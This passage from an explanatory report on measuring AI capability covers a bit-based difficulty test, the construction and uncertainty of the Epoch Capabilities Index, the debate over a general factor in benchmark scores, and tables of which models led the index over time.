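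The test calculates difficulty before any examinee attempts the question. A small reference model looks at the series together with various hints, and the program finds the cheapest hint that lets the reference model continue it correctly:

difficulty in bits = cost of the cheapest hint + log₂(number of tokens needed to use it)

The lower the probability the reference model assigns to a hint, given the series, the more bits the hint adds to the difficulty. A hint with a probability of one in 2^30, or about one in a billion, adds 30 bits. If the reference model then needs 1,024 tokens of reasoning, that adds 10 bits, for a difficulty of 40. Each additional bit doubles the work for a solver that searches through possible rules in the best general order. The result is an upper limit, because the program may have missed a hint that adds fewer bits.

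With Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the reference, 51 of the 151 generated series passed every check. Twelve models then took the test, and difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success. This is better evidence than agreement between two leaderboards, because the difficulties came from a weaker model and didn't use the examinees' results. The hardest items were well beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest examinee, whose fitted success rate fell below one third at 190 bits. The hardest item was at 380 bits.

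Abilities measured this way correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the ten models that appear in both. Hernández-Orallo presents bits as a ratio scale, but the ratios depend on the reference model. The difficulty at which GPT-5.6 Sol solves two thirds of the items is 1.9 times that of Claude Haiku 4.5 with Qwen3-14B as the reference and 2.2 times with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The range of difficulty beyond GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on the reference, and shrinks from 190 bits to 9 with Phi-4. Every item is a series to continue, mostly drawn from Western culture and written in English, so a high score shows skill at finding patterns, which is only one part of general capability.

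## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many tests into one scale

Hernández-Orallo's test measures one skill, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of existing benchmarks, in subjects from common sense to research mathematics, into one score per model. It needs no voters or judging panel of its own. Epoch AI uses only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out Elo-style ratings.

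### Linking tests through shared models

Epoch AI points out that models improve too quickly to spend long between the bottom and the top of any one benchmark. A test that separates this year's models is therefore usually of little use for comparing them with models from three years earlier.

Two models that never took a useful test in common can still be compared through a third test, or a chain of them. Here is an invented case:

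| | Old test | Middle test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 80% | 30% | not taken |
| Late model | not taken | 90% | 40% |

Suppose that scores on all three tests follow the S-curve of item response theory with a slope of 1. A model's capability minus a test's difficulty is then the natural logarithm of its odds of success, ln(score / (1 − score)). This difference is 1.39 for the early model on the old test and −0.85 on the middle one, so the middle test is 2.2 units harder. The late model's difference on the middle test is 2.20, so it is 3.0 units more capable than the early model. By the same arithmetic, the new test is 2.6 units harder than the middle one. We can also fill in the empty cells. The late model would score about 99% on the old test and the early model about 3% on the new one, so running those two tests would have told us little.

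Real tests have different slopes, which analysts must also estimate, so one model per pair of tests isn't enough. Errors also add up along the chain. A flaw in the middle test affects every comparison that runs through it.

For their paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about seven scores per model and less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models add little overlap.

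### The formula and a worked example

Ho and colleagues apply the item response formula to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and the slope α depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of capability, and α is large. The curve runs from 0% to 100%, which is a simplification because guessing averages 25% on four-option questions and mistakes in an answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

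The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them using least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme estimates. This takes a few seconds. The program receives no release dates or figures for computing power, so nothing in the method forces it to rate newer models higher.

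The Epoch Capabilities Index sets its scale's arbitrary zero and unit by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Any other benchmark would have worked as well.

On this scale, they estimated GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) at 2.65, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. The next table shows the scores that the formula predicts on WinoGrande and on an invented harder test:

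| Model | Capability | WinoGrande (D = 0, α = 1) | Invented test (D = 2.4, α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 68% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 8% |

For GPT-5 on the harder test, 3 × (2.65 − 2.4) is 0.75, and σ(0.75) is 68%. The same 0.56-unit gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 produces a difference of 4 percentage points on the easy test and 40 on the hard one.

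The easy test also measures capability much less precisely at this level. If a few badly marked questions put GPT-5's score off by 2 percentage points, its estimated capability would shift by about 0.32 units on WinoGrande and 0.03 on the harder test. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the error would equal about seven months of progress on WinoGrande and three weeks on the harder test.

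Nobody sets the benchmarks' weights by hand, but choosing which benchmarks to include has much the same effect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They used average scores because results for individual questions often aren't available. For simplicity, they also assume that one number can describe a model's capability, though they say this isn't true.

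### The public index

The public ECI applies the same formula to a growing collection of results. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI calculates the fit on a raw scale and then converts it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

This conversion allows a rough check of how stable the estimates are. The paper's figures become 147 for OpenAI's o3, 137 for GPT-4.5 and 125 for GPT-4. In Epoch AI's table from the summer of 2026, after Epoch added many newer models, the same three models score 147.1, 137.6 and 126.2.

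Epoch AI fixes the scores of the two anchors, so they have no margin of error. Any error in their raw positions affects the other models' scores instead. If GPT-5's raw distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 5% larger than estimated, a model at 174 would drop by about two points, even with the same test results. The effect grows with distance from the anchors, and the newest models are now further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

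A model currently enters the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after Epoch AI normalises them. A model with ten scores of 0.95 would not qualify. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 and 1.

Many models can run at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning. Aigazine reports that the index used to score these settings separately but now takes each model's strongest result. This gives one number per model and is suited to measuring what a model can do at its best. It also favours models with many settings, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. Private testing favoured companies on Chatbot Arena for the same reason. If five settings were equally good and each result had a standard error of 2 percentage points, the best of the five would on average be 2.3 points too high.

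A model's score can also change after it is published. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that one fit covers all the data, so a new result for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and with it the scores of other models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier table and 153.06 in the one from summer 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 in that table and 162 when Epoch AI assessed GPT-6 Astra. Changes of about a point matter little over several years, but they can reverse a narrow lead. Calculations of how long one model trailed another should therefore use scores from the same fit.

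### How the index handles uncertainty

The error bars in the original paper showed how far one estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse. They measured sensitivity, not the probability that the true value lay within the bars. Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

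The Bayesian model starts with a wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties and gives more weight to the combinations that best predict the observed scores. It produces thousands of plausible scales rather than a single best one. An AI model's ECI is its average position across these scales, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of positions. An analyst can compare two AI models by counting the scales on which one ranks above the other. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because both positions on any one scale depend on the same benchmark difficulties.

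The model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the predicted score and s is the benchmark's noise at a predicted score of 50%, then

standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

If s is 5 percentage points, the expected scatter is 5 points at a predicted score of 50%, 3 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%. The S-curve is flat near the top, so the smaller scatter in scores there doesn't mean capability is measured more precisely.

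The steeper a test's slope, the sooner its curve flattens. Epoch AI's example compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Epoch AI has measured gains of roughly 14 points a year for the leading models since September 2024. At that pace, they would go from 20% to 80% in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore more precise for models near its difficulty, but it becomes uninformative much sooner.

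Epoch AI replaces every score above 0.999 with 0.999, because only an infinitely capable model would be expected to score exactly 100% on the S-curve, and the distribution that describes the noise can't produce exact zeros or ones. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model predicted to score 99.9% is 11 points more capable than one predicted to score 99%. The choice of cap should change a model's ECI by much less than that, because the model's other results pull the estimate back. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the cap does affect the index.

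*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates saturation with a toy model fitted to Epoch AI's data. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would put a model at 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. Very low scores can also mislead. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because almost every model still scored near the bottom, where the curve is flat.

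### A check against METR's time horizon

The ECI could fit its own benchmarks well and still fail to predict anything else, so Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. For example, a model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours. A time horizon has a direct meaning, unlike an ECI score, but it covers a narrower range of work.

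Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested the line on the rest. The R² was 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm. The fitted line is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives a time horizon of about 23 minutes for GPT-4.5 and three hours for GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched the public index, one doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points on the index.

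Joining the benchmarks improved the predictions. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had results for enough of METR's models to try the same prediction from a single benchmark, and the median R² across those 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, had a negative R², which means its line did worse than guessing the average every time. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

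METR's tasks were not among the inputs to the ECI at launch, so shared tasks don't explain the agreement. It is still weaker evidence than 0.85 suggests, because both measures rise steeply from older models to newer ones, and almost any two measures of progress would correlate over such a range. The prediction errors are also nearly 40% as large as the overall spread of the logarithms, so the predictions are accurate enough to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5, but not to tell which of two neighbouring models is ahead.

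Both measures also show progress speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in their own data, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their detection method also reported an acceleration, on average, in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

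METR's measure may no longer provide this kind of check for the newest models. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the old relationship still held, a model with an ECI of 174 would have a time horizon of roughly 80 to 125 hours, or two to three working weeks. METR would need a good number of tasks that long and some longer ones, and would have to know how long people take to finish them.

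Some analysts have instead used the index to predict the time horizon. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does this for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Such predictions may be useful, but they can't confirm the index, because they assume the relationship between the index and the time horizon that a check would have to test.

### Selective reporting

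Some of the data comes from the companies that make the models. A developer chooses which results to publish and has an obvious reason to leave out the bad ones. The fit uses only the available scores, so it doesn't account for the fact that some may be missing because they were low.

Suppose a developer runs eight tests on a model, and each test's estimate of the model's capability has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points. If the developer publishes only the four most favorable results and they count equally, the model's score will be 2.9 points too high on average. That is about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace, and more than the gaps between many leading models.

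As safeguards, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. It includes both kinds of result whether the model scores well or badly. If Epoch AI added four such results to the developer's four in the example, the expected error would fall by half, to about 1.5 points. Its own runs also use a consistent setup, while outside results may differ in the prompt, the computing budget or the software around the model.

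These safeguards reduce the bias but don't remove it. They probably work least well just after a release, when much of the available evidence may come from the developer's announcement. They also can't correct for benchmark optimisation, because a model tuned to a test will do well on it no matter who runs it.

Anthropic now publishes a version of the index that also uses its own internal benchmarks. AB Statistical Consulting had to read that version's values off a plot because Anthropic gave no table. Outsiders can't rerun the internal benchmarks, so Epoch AI's safeguards don't cover it.

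### The leading models in 2026

Epoch AI's table from the summer of 2026 gives 90% intervals for models released up to early August. These were the four highest scores at that time, followed by two of the strongest Chinese models:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
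| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of one another, but each of their intervals is about 6 points wide. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 61% chance that Claude Fable 5 was really ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro and about a 98% chance that it was ahead of Kimi K3. The index is therefore precise enough to separate the leaders from a model five points behind, but not to identify with any confidence which leader was first. The intervals cover noise in the scores, given the formula and the tests, but not the effects of selective reporting or a different choice of benchmarks.

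The leaders have changed since then. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Neither announcement gave uncertainty intervals. If the uncertainty is about the same as in the summer, 174 is clearly above Claude Fable 5's 162.5. The 8-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because the two scores were published at different times, and refitting may account for part of it. OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 Astra, and by late November it and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places.

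No ECI score marks the human level, so a record score doesn't show what a model can be trusted to do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

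## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

A single ECI score makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examined how far this is true of the data behind the index, and what a single number leaves out.

### A large component and a small one

Epoch AI used principal component analysis on a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Each component is a weighted sum of the columns, so it gives every model one new score. The first component uses the weights that capture as much as possible of the variance, the spread of results between models. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on.

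The size of the main component depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, then

main component's share of the variance = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For 20 unrelated tests the share is only 5%. If their correlations are all 0.5, it rises to 52.5%.

Epoch AI limited the analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The main component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores higher on it tends to do better at science questions, programming and mathematics.

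Epoch AI then compared the remaining components with those that appear in random data of the same shape. All but one looked like noise, and that one was borderline. It gave these benchmarks the most weight:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a computer | 0.35 |
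| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | physics puzzles in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if, relative to its general capability, it is better at agentic tasks (multi-step tasks that use software tools) and worse at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Models of such different capability can both score low because the component is constructed to be uncorrelated with general capability.

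The result depends partly on estimated scores, because most models have no score on most benchmarks. Epoch AI filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. For a Claude model, those are probably often other Claude models, so the estimates may make Claude models look more alike than they are. The estimates may also enlarge the main component, since a score based on similar models can't reflect a model's unusual strength or weakness.

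### Newer models are better at everything

In 2026 Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One passage of the analysis swaps the last two figures and counts 15 benchmarks.)

Tests with these correlations still often rank two models differently. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, two tests with a correlation of 0.68 put a random pair of models in the same order about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated tests. At a correlation of 0.79, this rises to about 80%, so tests in the same field agree only slightly more often than tests in different fields.

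Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks spanning many years will correlate because models released far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Its data on METR's time horizons run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other tests.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are three generations of models, with average scores of 30, 50 and 70 on both a mathematics test and a writing test. Each generation has four models: one scores 5 points above its generation's average on both tests, one scores 5 points below on both, one scores 5 above in mathematics and 5 below in writing, and one does the reverse. The correlation between mathematics and writing scores is 0.91 across all 12 models, but zero within each generation.

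Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tried to reduce this problem by analysing each period separately. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the main component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Its share fell to 80% among seven models from the following months, and to 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared.

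A decline would make sense if developers had begun to specialise, but the last figure provides almost no evidence of one. With only four models and four unrelated tests, the main component would explain about 60% of the variance on average by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

The broader point holds without that result. Much of the evidence for a general factor comes from comparing old models with new ones, but people choosing between today's leading models are comparing models of the same generation.

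### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers raise them together because customers want all of them.

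AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. Godfrey Thomson replied that scores could also correlate because each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests draw on too. In that case g would summarise the scores without causing them. Krakauer applies the distinction to AI models, whose scores might rise together because the models share a way of reasoning, or merely because they share training data and keep improving.

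Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence that benchmark scores reflect many abilities rather than one. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to do if one kind of training improved everything. But this spending doesn't rule out the possibility that training on one task greatly improves performance on others.

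The most direct test for a general ability would be to train a model further in one field, change nothing else, and see whether it improved in others. As Kearns points out, statistical analysis of existing scores can't establish what causes them.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to a natural experiment with 15 models. Those built to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at understanding people's beliefs and intentions. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. This suggests that reasoning carries over between fields more than knowledge does. However, OpenAI hasn't published what it trained its reasoning models on, so their better understanding of people may have come from social training data.

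As a test that takes less work, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on, then checking whether it correlates with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what counts as unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which biases the choice.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) comes close to such a test. Ten models took adapted versions of three clinical tests: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Scores correlated positively with standard benchmarks, as expected if they reflect a single ability, but the models also had weaknesses that a single ability wouldn't explain. On one version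 of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when given only pictures and 0.99 when given pictures with a text description that added no new information.

These clinical tests are decades old and widely described, so they may not be unusual tasks for models. The evidence seems to me to fit a middle case, in which training carries over to related skills but doesn't improve every field at the same rate.

### What factor analyses have found

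Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis, but it allows for errors specific to each test, such as those caused by confusing instructions, and looks for factors only in what the tests share. Kearns reviews two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 AI models and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The factors were correlated, and the three-factor model fit the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit that runs up to 1, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample.

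Ilić and Gignac (2024) reduced 3,862 open models to 591 by removing near-duplicates. They tried to sort the tests into categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A statistical model with one general factor and one narrower factor fitted well, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

Kearns suspects that this general factor is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters in a model. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, so methods developed for human test takers don't allow for it. To test this, Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from the puzzle collection BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis again found a dominant factor, and it was related to parameter count.

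Kearns's remedy, the "structured capabilities model", lets an AI model's size influence the factors directly and relates ability to score with an S-curve instead of a straight line. Three smaller factors then replace the dominant one. They correspond roughly to simple parsing and counting, semantic intuition, and multi-step reasoning.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
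| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM benchmark collection | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Kearns, ordinary factor analysis | 4,395 | 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard | 72% of shared variance |
| Kearns, with size and S-curve | 4,395 | 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard | 41% of shared variance |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Epoch AI | at least 8 scores each | benchmarks since 2023 | about 50% |

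The thesis's own results cast doubt on Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion created by size. Using the S-curve without size data gave nearly the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered their average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the shared pattern remained. The three factors may also correlate with one another, in which case a general ability could still underlie them.

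The remedy improved prediction slightly at most. Kearns predicted scores on each group of questions from scores on the other 18, with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one group of questions. The method also requires each model's size, which companies seldom disclose for their leading closed models.

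### Lewis's case against equal units

Even if one ability did explain the scores, we might not be able to measure it in equal units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no current measure can. Inferring capability from a score takes two steps, first from the score to what the test measures, and then from that to capability itself. The models' order will still be roughly right if both steps are only approximate, but comparing the distances between models requires both to be almost exact.

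Each correct answer adds the same amount to a test score, but how much an extra percentage point matters depends on the task. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be useless until most of the remaining errors are gone, while a system that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts could already be transformative.

Elo ratings have a real unit, the odds of winning. That unit suits chess because being good at chess means little more than beating other players. When a judge picks the winner, the odds also depend on how small a difference the judge can detect. Lewis imagines two job applicants, one of whom is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose the better applicant, so the two will have very different ratings. An employer who notices only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random, so their ratings will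 be nearly equal. Likewise, a large lead on a voting site may mean that one model is much better, or that it is slightly better in a way that voters easily notice.

The ECI gets its units from the S-curve that links capability to scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scores of 50%, 73% and 88% are equally spaced in capability. If the link were a straight line, the gap between the first two would be about 1.5 times the gap between the last two. It is hard to tell from the data which is right. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted about as well as the S-curve. Allowing each benchmark its own curve shape would be more realistic, but the scale would then show only the order of the models.

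The set of benchmarks also changes with the models. If researchers add difficult coding tests, a model that is strong at coding will rise in the index partly because coding now has more weight. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and that many of them test reasoning. These newer benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, so they may account for some of the ECI's acceleration in 2024.

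METR's time horizons accelerated in the same year, but Lewis suggests a similar cause. METR's tests combine very short software tasks with longer ones, and the speed-up came roughly when models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Lewis says the evidence is far from conclusive. The newer tests may really be steeper, and if so, the index is right to treat them that way.

Time horizons are measured in minutes, but treating each minute as an equal unit of capability leads to odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. By that measure, the 426-minute gain from a single update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

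### What can be done without equal units, and attempts to supply them

Many comparisons need only the order of the models, including estimates of a lag in months that don't rely on a trend line. Replacing ECI scores with ranks also changes little, since Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between the two.

Lewis also allows that we can sometimes tell which of two gaps is larger without being able to measure either. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-5 is plainly larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This doesn't help much with the gaps between the current leaders, because those are all small.

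Other researchers have tried to build better units. Zhou and colleagues object that scales from factor analysis and item response theory depend on which models and tests are in the sample. Their method, ADeLe, starts by having a language model use written rubrics to rate the demands of each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and length. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

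*ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, measures each ability with questions that demand more of that ability than of any other. A model's score for the ability is the level of demand at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores, whereas on the ECI it can. Each model gets a profile of scores across abilities rather than a single number. If a question demands level 4 in an ability where the model has only level 2, the model will probably fail, however strong its other abilities are.

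Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that its method was about 88% accurate at predicting whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks. Like the agreement rates of AI judges, that figure is hard to assess without knowing how often making the same guess every time would be right, though Microsoft says the method beat existing ones. Microsoft also found that newer models were generally better than older ones, but not on every ability, which is a reason to keep the ability profile.

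The levels were meant to share a common unit, with each step up leaving a tenth as many people in the world able to answer a question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) checked this against human results on school and reasoning tests. One step divided the estimated share of people who succeed by about 32 for length, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, and hardly changed it for comprehension. Two levels of knowledge are therefore a smaller step than one level of length, so gaps in different parts of a profile aren't comparable until someone recalibrates the levels.

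Romero and colleagues propose a separate conversion for each ability, but the conversions are still unreliable. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers used language models to estimate how everyone would do from the results of particular groups. They checked this method by using the models to predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's. It worked well on one set of reasoning tests. On TIMSS, an international school test, the predictions had correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results.

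Measuring the best models this way would be even harder, because it would require questions that very few people can answer, and there is little data on how people do on such questions. A successful calibration would measure how rare an ability is among people. Rarity is a clear and useful unit, but equal steps in rarity aren't necessarily equal steps in capability.

### Comparing the leading models

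Ranking models within one field is the easiest comparison to defend because it requires less agreement about how to weight different skills, and results can be compared across several tests of the same skill. When GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI, it led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering ones. The software engineering results would have been more useful than the overall rank to a buyer who needed a programming model.

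The overall ranking of two models is reliable when the gap between their scores is well beyond the noise and the higher-scoring model is ahead in most fields. When the leading models are a point or two apart, more testing would narrow the error bars, but if one is better at agentic work and the other at mathematics, their order still depends on how much weight each field gets in the overall score.

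The size of a capability gap is the weakest basis for comparison, because no current scale is known to have equal units of capability. Even a single estimate of the delay in months can hide differences between fields, since a model may be two months behind the leader in programming and a year behind in mathematics.

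## GPT-4's year in the lead and the faster turnover since

In July 2026, Epoch AI published a count of how long each model had held first place on the ECI. The count depends only on the order of the models, which is the easiest part of the ECI to trust. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1, and the median was about seven weeks.

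### The sequence of leaders

The table below lists every model that scored higher than all earlier ones. It uses scores that Epoch AI published slightly later, which cover releases up to early August 2026.

| Model | Company | Took the lead | ECI | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
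| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 144.6 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
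| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | at least 54 |

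The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, starting with Claude 3 Opus. The table also has 17 leaders after GPT-4, but the last is Claude Fable 5, and in July Epoch AI still had GPT-5.5 Pro in first place. Epoch AI's 17 may therefore include GPT-4. This has little effect on the median, which is 48 days for the 16 completed stays after GPT-4.

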